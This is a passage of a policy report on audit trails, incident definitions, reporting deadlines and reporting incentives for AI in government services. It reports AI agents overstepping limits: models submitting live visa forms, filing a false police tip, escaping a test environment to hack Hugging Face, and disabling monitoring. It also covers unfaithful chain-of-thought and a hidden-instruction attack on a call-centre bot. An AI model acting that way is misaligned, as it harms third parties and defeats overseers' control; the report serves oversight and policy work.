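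This design also helps when the law requires an agency to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content after the retention period but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified and the outcome of each decision remains on record. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. A simple hash of a caller's telephone number may not hide it, because a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers within minutes. Agencies need to calculate such hashes with a secret key or leave the values out.

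Secrecy also limits what an audit trail can record or reveal. People could use a published log of a fraud-detection system to evade it, and some suppliers' contracts prohibit customers from recording parts of a model's output. These are reasons to restrict access to an audit trail, and occasionally to leave out a field, but not to do without one. Agencies may also keep few records to protect themselves, which a mandatory list of fields would prevent. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* warns that logs can become evidence before inspectors general, courts and Congress, and that an organisation that recorded a problem and ignored it may be worse off than one that never knew.

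### Standards in progress

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had reached its final draft when StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed it. The standard describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and its developers intend organisations to use it alongside a risk management system. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* links the European version to the AI Act and lists June 2027 as its publication date.

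Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a draft audit format for AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The format uses a hash chain and optional digital signatures. Central bodies need not wait for either document. An agency that already records the ten fields can convert them to a common format later, but adopting a format won't restore fields it never recorded.

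### Running the system again

A reviewer with a complete and untampered record can establish what the voicebot told the veteran. It is harder to find out why the voicebot said it, or how many other callers heard the same thing. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails show the order of events but not what caused them.

An investigator can check ordinary software by running the same input again, but a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its second answer may differ from the first. Turning the randomness off helps, but small differences in how the supplier's computers carry out the calculations can still change the answer. If the voicebot gives the wrong deadline 2% of the time, someone who asks it the same question 20 times has only a 33% chance of hearing the mistake, and someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance. An office that gets the right answer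 a few times and concludes that the veteran misheard may well be wrong. The stored output is better evidence of what happened on the call than any number of repeats, though repeats help estimate how often the mistake occurs.

A call can be repeated only while the model that took it is still available. Suppliers replace and withdraw versions, so by September the office may be unable to run the model it used in March. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of the proprietary software in their decision systems, and to keep the right to test it for an audit, investigation or court case. This works for software that a department installs on its own machines, but a company that sells access to a large model over the internet is unlikely to hand over a copy. US records law doesn't help,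 because the National Archives does not count commercial products such as ChatGPT as federal records.

A cheaper precaution is to test each version before it becomes unavailable. The office could ask the outgoing model a fixed set of questions, perhaps 100 times each, and keep the answers. A later reviewer could not ask that model anything new, but could see how often it got appeal deadlines wrong.

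### Asking the model why

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor can't assume that this text accurately explains the answer. Researchers have tested its accuracy by adding a hint at a particular answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. In a benefits office, an old note in the file that calls the claimant "difficult" could have the same effect as a hint. The model might refuse the claim because of the note but give a plausible explanation about missing documents instead.

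Stated reasoning still has some value. Models that reason before answering are more faithful in this respect than models that don't, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to complete the task. On easier questions, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another way to check whether the answer depends on the reasoning, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, add mistakes to it or reword it. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

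Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their record. They argue that it varies between suppliers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and that contracts may forbid customers to log it. That seems right for a minimum standard. An agency that can lawfully keep the reasoning should still do so for high-impact systems, because it may give investigators a lead, such as a mention of the note in the file. But the agency should label the text as model output and should not copy it into a refusal letter as the reason for the decision, because the official who signs the letter has to supply that reason.

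A reviewer can also test an explanation directly. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor cited as decisive and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Suppose a system flags a claim as suspicious and gives a missing employer's letter as the reason. The reviewer adds the letter and runs both versions of the claim 50 times. If the system flags the claim 45 times without the letter and 44 times with it, the missing letter was not the real reason. Like any repeat, this test needs the original model, so agencies should run it on a sample of decisions while the system is in service, before anyone has complained.

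## What counts as an AI incident, and how soon must it be reported?

US civilian agencies must report a cybersecurity incident within one hour after their central security or IT staff identify it. They have no general federal deadline for reporting an AI system that gives people wrong answers or decisions. One reason is that most reporting rules concern break-ins, catastrophes or AI agents that overstep their limits, and these categories don't include errors such as a voicebot misquoting an appeal deadline.

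### Four definitions

Under US federal law, an event is a cybersecurity incident if it puts the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system at risk without lawful authority. An event also counts if it breaks, or imminently threatens to break, a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy. A voicebot that misstates benefits law normally falls outside this definition, because nobody has seen or changed anything without permission.

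The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, published a wider but non-binding definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, a system can cause an incident while working as its builders intended.

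The EU AI Act is binding and sets a higher bar, which excludes close calls. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A lost benefits appeal would count only under the last category, and the clerk who discovers the mistake may not know whether it qualifies.

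In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA added a category called the control incident. It occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is affected. An action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions does not count, because the agent was following instructions. The agencies explain that the AI is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being asked causes both, but an unauthorised payment may be only a control incident.

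An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the joint text requires no such impact. An agent that disables its own monitoring during a test would meet the joint definition but perhaps not the press release's. Agencies should want to know about that agent before it goes into service.

The table applies the four definitions to five events. The EU column assumes that the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply.

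| Event | US cybersecurity incident | OECD | EU serious incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster tricks the voicebot into reading out a stranger's claim | Yes | Incident | Possibly, as a breach of privacy rights | No, because an attacker directed it |
| An agent files a form on a live site instead of a practice copy, without causing harm | Doubtful | Hazard at most | No | Yes |
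| The voicebot gives a veteran the wrong deadline and he loses his appeal | No | Probably an incident | Only if it breaches a fundamental-rights duty | No |
| A clerk corrects the wrong deadline in time | No | Hazard | No | No |
| A fraud detector works as built but stops lawful payments | No | Incident, if it violates rights or causes another listed harm | Only if it breaches a fundamental-rights duty | No |

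The fraud detector case is the easiest to overlook. Suppose its designers built it to stop payments to anyone who has given three addresses in a year, and most of the people affected are tenants who move often. Staff who look for malfunctions will find none, because there is no bug, intruder or broken limit. The case is not a control near-miss either, because the agencies define those as events that risked becoming control incidents.

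### A false match in a police report

A case from England shows how an AI error can affect a public decision without fitting most of these definitions. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, after advice from West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI. On 12 January 2026 he wrote to them that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired that week.

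It would be safest to call Copilot's invention of a match an OECD hazard. The match was one of several problems with the force's evidence, so it is hard to show that the AI error caused the ban. Nobody had attacked Copilot, and it had not acted outside its permissions. It is also debatable whether it had malfunctioned, because language models are prone to inventing plausible facts.

The force took about three months to trace the error to Copilot, and did so under questioning from MPs, not because of a duty to report AI incidents. A useful duty would have to apply whenever an official relies on a false AI output in a decision about the public, even if there is no proof that the output changed the decision.

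### Comparing events with what the agency promised

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes treating any event that weakens a developer's "national security case" as an incident, even if nobody has been harmed. The developer would write this case before releasing a powerful system, giving claims about why the system is safe enough and evidence for each. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The proposal draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where close calls and early warning signs also count.

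Ortega's proposal covers only extreme threats from the most advanced systems, but agencies could use the same method. If the voicebot's impact assessment states that the voicebot quotes deadlines from the current guide, a call in which it gives a wrong deadline weakens that claim. If the fraud detector's assessment states that the detector stops few lawful payments, a run of successful appeals weakens that claim, even though the software works as built.

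An agency that claims little about its system would have few incidents to report, so the central body would need to set some of the claims itself, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers about deadlines. It would also need to set a threshold for reporting. Without one, an office that expects one wrong answer in a hundred calls would file hundreds of reports a day.

### The visa applications

Two cases from Anthropic show how much time can pass between an AI failure and a report. In the first, the visa case, an Anthropic model used a live State Department form instead of a practice copy. A department official said that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and that it compromised no department systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

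Anthropic told the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application and more than five weeks after the last. The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers this and other episodes. In most of them, its models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

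The harm was slight, so a rule based only on harm would probably not cover the case. But if someone had caught the single application in May, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the model filed 19 more.

### The false tip and its three dates

In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, Fortune reported in October 2026. According to Hoefer, the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

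In this case, the event occurred in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October. If "late September" means the 21st or later, detection took at least seven weeks. If the police heard by 9 October, when Anthropic published its report, they heard less than three weeks after detection. So around three-quarters of the delay, or more, came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

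Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. It later apologised and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

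A reporting deadline would have helped in Australia. To shorten a delay like Philadelphia's, a minimum standard also has to set how often someone must check the logs. If the benefits office reviews its voicebot's unusual calls every week, a fault the review can catch should be found within about seven days.

### What the White House demanded

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, responded to the Anthropic disclosures by telling AI companies that they must report and remedy incidents. According to Aydogan, the task force described this as a national security obligation, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement.

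At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, to build a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The task force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027.

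In November the task force tried to encourage reporting by advising federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). That advice concerned companies affected by AI-driven attacks, so it did not make the October demand on developers enforceable. The timing was also awkward because the law that supports the sharing of cyber information was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026).

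Fischer and Presta note that, as of 30 November, no federal law clearly required companies to report when their agents broke out of test environments. The demand was addressed to companies, so it does not oblige a benefits office to report incidents involving its own voicebot.

### The ten October practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for developers came out the day after the task force's meeting. There are ten:

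1. Build technical controls. Give the agent only the access it needs, limit it to approved network addresses where possible, state the bounds of the task, and be able to stop it quickly.
2. Prepare the staff. Define incidents and near-misses, score their severity, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report problems.
3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Check that the monitoring works and protect it from interference.
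5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Limit the damage and shut down unwanted activity.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work.
8. Coordinate with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

Federal agencies advise against relying only on AI to monitor other AI, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Yet the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want executives to hear the risks before helping decide whether to pause or restart a project.

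A benefits office could adopt much of this list at low cost. The channel for outside reports may be the best value, because a caller who gets a wrong answer, or a police force that gets a strange tip, needs somewhere to report it other than a general inbox.

Containment requires more planning. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a hypothetical call-centre bot that starts telling customers that all returns are free, because somebody has hidden an instruction in its list of common questions. One company built the model, another adapted it and a third ran it. None has a record of the change, so nobody finds the cause and the whole project goes back to a trial. The institute recommends judging readiness by whether staff can see what an AI system is doing and can stop or isolate the faulty part. For the voicebot, isolating the fault could mean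 sending all questions about appeals to a clerk while the bot still gives out opening hours.

It remains unclear who should report when a supplier's model fails inside an agency's system, so the supplier and the agency can each assume that the other will. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

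### The deadlines

State laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, set reporting deadlines for developers but cover very few events. California's SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to GovAI, California officials said this did not meet the state's threshold. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

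The EU's reporting rules are less settled. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest models. The office found the report inadequate and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required a report. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

Critical infrastructure companies in the United States will have separate deadlines under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA. They will have 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The final rule was still pending on 28 September (Poireault, *US*, 2026).

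| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, cybersecurity incident | Central security or IT staff identify the incident | 1 hour | CISA | In force |
| US federal agencies, major cybersecurity incident | The agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred | 7 days | Congress | In force |
| CIRCIA | The company reasonably believes that an incident occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Final rule pending in late September 2026 |
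| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier or, in some cases, the user becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | High-risk duties start from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | No fixed point in the Act | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | In force |
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
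| New York RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From the start of 2027 |
| Ortega's proposal | The developer discovers the incident | 24 hours | A government agency | Proposed |

Of the rules in this table, only the federal cybersecurity rules require a US agency to report incidents itself. The frontier laws also don't cover AI that has no large developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers used freely available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. An agency that runs an open model on its own machines may likewise have no supplier that is required to report the model's failures.

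When a reporting limit starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose a caller complains about a wrong deadline on 1 March, a supervisor finds two similar calls on 4 March, giving reasonable suspicion of a fault, and an analyst confirms the fault on 20 March. A 72-hour limit expires on 4, 7 or 23 March, depending on whether it starts with the complaint, the suspicion or the confirmation. Starting with confirmation gives agencies a reason to investigate slowly, while starting with every complaint would send the central body too many reports. Reasonable suspicion is the best of the three, and the agency should record the date it arose.

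### What to put in the report

Two published templates offer a starting point. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria, most of them optional, on matters such as the harm, the people affected, the data and the model. CSET's *AI Incidents* (2025), by Dixon and Frase, groups the information into the type of incident, the nature and severity of harm, technical data, those affected, and the context. A minimum report from an agency could combine them as follows:

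- the agency, the system, the supplier and the model version
- when the event began and ended, when somebody first suspected it, how it came to light, and when the agency told those affected
- what happened, in plain words, and whether it was an incident or a near-miss
- whether it involved an attack, an action outside the system's limits, a wrong output, or a system that worked as built but caused harm
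- how many people it affected and what they lost, with a range if the number is uncertain
- what the system was for, and what officials did with its output
- its actual and potential severity
- what the agency has done to stop it, inform people and correct their cases
- where the evidence is, starting with the relevant entries in the audit trail
- what the agency still does not know, and when it will send an update

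The agency should not have to complete all of this before sending its first notice. On the first day, the benefits office might know only that the voicebot gave three callers the wrong deadline, that it runs on a particular supplier's model, and that clerks have taken over questions about appeals. That is enough for the central body to warn other offices that use the same product. The report need not include the callers' names, because an investigator can find them through the audit trail.

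### How to rate severity

NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to score the severity of control incidents, but list severity scores among the areas for future work. They suggest considering what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. For government services, it also matters how many people an incident affected and whether the agency can undo the harm. A four-level scale could use the time limits that other rules have already set:

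| Level | Test | Voicebot example | First notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near-miss | No harm, but a foreseeable risk of it | A clerk corrects a wrong deadline before the caller relies on it | Monthly summary |
| 2. Limited | Few people affected, and the agency can fully undo the harm | Ten callers miss a deadline, and the office accepts their late appeals | 15 days |
| 3. Serious | Lasting harm to someone, many people affected, or a significant action outside the system's limits | The bot changes a claimant's bank details without permission | 72 hours |
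| 4. Critical | Death, serious injury or an imminent risk of either | The bot gives a violent former partner a claimant's address | 24 hours |

Each incident needs one score for what happened and another for what could easily have happened, and the higher score should set the reporting deadline. The visa applications did almost no damage, so the incident's actual severity was low. But the model had repeatedly acted on a live government system it was not supposed to use, which would put the incident's potential severity at level 3. If an agency cannot yet tell how many people a fault has affected, it should choose the higher plausible level and lower it later. An office that waits for an exact count could spend weeks listening to recordings while the voicebot keeps giving callers the wrong date.

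## Will agencies and suppliers report candidly?

Many agencies and suppliers will not report candidly, even where they are required to. Somebody has to notice the failure, recognise that AI played a part, have somewhere to report it and feel safe doing so. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gives its clinicians two general-purpose AI chat tools, but inspectors who searched its patient-safety reports found no mention of AI.

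The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) describes a search of the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports of medical errors and close calls a year. VA cannot measure how often clinicians use the chat tools, but staff had shared 135 prompts in one internal app, and 79 of them were clinical, mostly for drafting notes.

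It is hard to believe that none of this ever went wrong. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which about 1.5% of sentences contained invented information. In 44% of those cases, or about one sentence in 150 overall, the invention could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected it. Clinicians may catch most such errors, but those are close calls, which the reporting system is also meant to record.

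### Why failures go unreported

Often nobody can tell that AI was involved in an incident. VA clinicians can paste a chat tool's output into a medical record, and nothing marks it as AI-written. If the note leaves out an allergy and the patient has a reaction, the safety manager will probably report it as a medication error.

The form's list of causes also had no entry for AI. VA shares the reporting system with the Defense Department, and in 2025 VA's patient-safety centre asked the Defense Health Agency to add an AI entry, but the two sides reached no formal decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's earlier memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI.

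VA had also decided that the chat tools were not high-impact, so it did not apply OMB's testing and monitoring practices to them. It did apply those practices to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

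VA now plans to add an AI category and train staff to use it, and aims to carry out all three of the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027. The category will help only when the person filling in the form knows that AI was involved, so VA also needs to label AI-written text.

Central bodies can be just as poorly informed. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, found that Britain's technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of new kinds of AI incident. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, the think tank proposed that government start by reporting failures in its own AI, perhaps by expanding the public record of algorithmic tools.

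People who recognise an AI failure may still not report it. A candid report can set out what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish the same facts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that organisations are unsure what liability they take on by documenting and sharing incidents. Suppliers also worry about exposing trade secrets and losing the next contract to a rival that reports nothing. An agency has to consider how the press and Congress will react, and it may have to switch off a system it depends on.

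### Aviation: voluntary reports to a neutral body

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

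NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to that crash. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others use it to report hazards and mistakes in confidence. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pays for the system, but NASA runs it because people are more willing to admit errors to a body that cannot punish them.

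The FAA also offers an incentive, whose terms appear in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

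The system has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. A high count is hard to interpret, however, because it can reflect more candour, more flights or more danger. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA saw the growth in reports between 2020 and 2023 as a good sign. But the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic in 2020, and NASA's annual figures show slightly more reports in 2019 (107,879) than in 2023 (106,087).

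### Automated driving: compulsory reports to the regulator

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has ordered named companies to report certain crashes. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles whose driver assistance can both steer and control speed. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report even alleged crashes they have not verified.

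| | Aviation | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals, mostly airline pilots | About 110 companies |
| What they report | Hazards, mistakes and near-misses | Crashes |
| Who receives it | NASA, which has no power to punish | NHTSA, which can order recalls |
| Time limit | 10 days, to qualify for protection | 5 days for severe crashes, the following month for others |
| Volume | Usually over 10,000 reports a month | About 9,600 reports and updates a year, as NHTSA estimates |
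| Time to complete | 30 minutes | 2 hours |

Mandatory reporting has not produced complete data on vehicle crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival because it learns about more of them. A manufacturer may never hear of a crash involving driver assistance unless the owner complains. Some companies have put their systems in the wrong category, and some crashes appear twice. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. They also don't have to report how far their vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone.

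NHTSA amended the order in 2025 to drop a one-day deadline, exclude many minor crashes and duplicate reports, and end monthly reports from companies with nothing to declare. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the yearly reporting burden fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) objected that the new version did little about companies that under-report.

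NHTSA also declined to require reports of near-misses, or independent checks of what companies submit, because of the extra work and delay. It does compare the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. A central AI body could do something similar with little effort by comparing an agency's incident reports with its appeals and complaints.

### Which features suit government AI

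An agency needs both compulsory and voluntary reporting. It should have to report serious incidents, as car companies do, because a voluntary system lets it stay silent about the worst ones. Its staff should also be able to report mistakes in confidence to a body with no control over the agency's budget, which rules out OMB. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests a similar mix for the AI industry, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

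Reports also need the context that the driving data lack. As with red-team results, an office that checks only a few calls will find few faults and may look better than one that checks thousands. Agencies should therefore report how many calls the system took and how many somebody checked, even when they found no faults.

Aviation's way of protecting identities will not work as well. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then destroys the original report. But if only one agency runs a voicebot for veterans' claims, deleting its name from a report about those claims does not hide which agency it was. And while a central body could destroy the clerk's original report, the agency must keep the audit trail because the veteran may need it for his appeal.

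### What GovAI recommends

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes changes to the state and EU rules for frontier developers. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near-misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent.
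5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why reporting rules should cover more than products on sale. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI revealed its agents' role. The agents were in an internal evaluation, so a rule limited to products on sale would not cover the case, even though the harm fell on another company.

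GovAI and NHTSA disagree about near-misses, and whether agencies should report them depends on what counts as one. Separate reports of all 508 jailbreak attempts that GOV.UK Chat's filters stopped would have been of little use. But if a voicebot's error gets past its filters and a clerk happens to catch it, that is worth reporting, because the safeguard failed and only luck or vigilance prevented harm.

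### Should the law protect those who report?

Supporters of legal protection argue that people will not hand over evidence against themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near-misses liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith. NASA's *Supporting Statement* predicts a significant loss of safety data if aviation reporters lose their protection. NASA has an interest in the programme, but 50 years of voluntary reports are substantial evidence that the arrangement works.

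A broad immunity could well let a careless supplier escape the consequences by filing a report, and make it harder for the veteran who lost his appeal to prove what went wrong. The FAA's version is much narrower, since it waives a penalty but not the finding of a violation, and does not apply to accidents. European aviation law goes further by making some reports compulsory while still protecting the people who file them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) offers this as a model for the EU's AI rules. The European protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

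Software suppliers also differ from the individuals who file NASA's reports. Those individuals may lose their livelihood over one mistake and, if they fly, share the danger with their passengers. A supplier is a company that can ask its lawyers whether reporting will cost more than staying silent. The aviation evidence therefore supports protecting a clerk or an engineer much more strongly than protecting their employer.

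A limited bargain with suppliers seems reasonable. An agency could agree not to impose contract penalties for a near-miss that the supplier reports promptly and fixes, unless the supplier hid or falsified anything. People who suffered harm could still sue, and the logs would remain available as evidence even if a court could not use the report itself. Suppliers also have to face some risk if they don't report, or those with a good chance of never being caught will still say nothing.

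The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns, on behalf of large AI developers, against rules under which sharing safety information with others inadvertently triggers a formal duty to report. Developers benefit from that position, but the concern is legitimate, because a company may stop warning others about new jailbreaks if doing so creates legal duties.

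### Staff and outside researchers

The people most likely to notice a failure are often the least able to report it. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most US federal employees who disclose lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, among other things. A clerk who notices that the voicebot gets 2% of deadlines wrong cannot be sure that the Act would protect a report about it. A minimum standard could remove this doubt by requiring agencies to accept any good-faith report about an AI system and forbidding them to punish whoever makes it. The standard needs to cover contractors' staff too, since they may be the only people who see the supplier's error logs.

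Outside researchers have partial protection. Since 2020 CISA has required civilian agencies to publish a policy for reporting security flaws and to promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. But a researcher who rings the voicebot 200 times and finds that it misquotes the law has not found a security flaw, and may have broken the supplier's terms of use. Agencies could extend their policies to harmful or unreliable AI behaviour, set limits on testing live services, and get suppliers to make the same promise.

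### Turning reports into lessons

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports reduces risk only if somebody learns from them. That requires both working out why individual incidents happened and looking for patterns across many.

At NASA, two analysts screen every report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, select some for full analysis and may telephone the reporter with questions. The reporter gets a dated slip as proof of filing. If the analysts see a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order anyone to act. They have issued about one alert for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that was hard to see in bad weather.

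A central AI office could follow much the same procedure. Suppose three benefits offices report that their voicebots, all built on the same model, are giving wrong appeal deadlines. The central office would combine the reports, alert every agency that uses the model, and write a test question with a known answer for them all to run. It should also require each agency to reply with its result, which NASA has no power to do. The clerk who first reported the problem should hear what happened, because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting.

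Too many reports can overwhelm this process. If every error produced one report, a voicebot that got 1% of its 50,000 daily calls wrong would generate 500 reports a day. NASA received 408 per working day in 2023 from all of US aviation. The central office would soon have a backlog, and a report about a leaked address could wait for weeks behind hundreds of identical complaints about deadlines.

Agencies should send one report per fault, with a count of the calls affected, and update it if the count rises sharply. Software can sort the reports and group likely duplicates, but people should read every report of serious harm and a random sample of the rest, to catch any the software has misjudged. Fixed categories protect privacy and make patterns easier to find, but a new kind of failure may fit none of them, so the form also needs space for a description.

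Processing incident reports is affordable but needs specialists. NASA spends about $3 million a year processing aviation reports, or roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 it expected in 2025. Airlines keep the cost down by forwarding about 85% of these reports from their own reporting systems, so pilots don't have to file twice. Agencies could likewise forward reports of AI failures from their existing complaint and patient-safety systems, once those systems have a box for AI.

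## How do the requirements reach AI that agencies buy?

The requirements reach AI that agencies buy mainly through contracts. OMB holds an agency responsible for testing and monitoring a high-impact system no matter who built it, but the supplier usually has the model and many of the logs, and is the first to know of any change. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the US government's shared purchasing contracts, has required a standard clause that gives agencies access to some of this. The clause applies to new contracts for systems built on large language models.

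Suppose the benefits office buys its voicebot from a small company, which builds it on a large developer's model and runs it on a third firm's cloud. The office has a contract only with the small company. If a veteran complains that the voicebot gave a wrong deadline, the office may need logs from the cloud firm and a version history from the developer, but neither firm has agreed to provide them.

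### What OMB tells agencies to ask for

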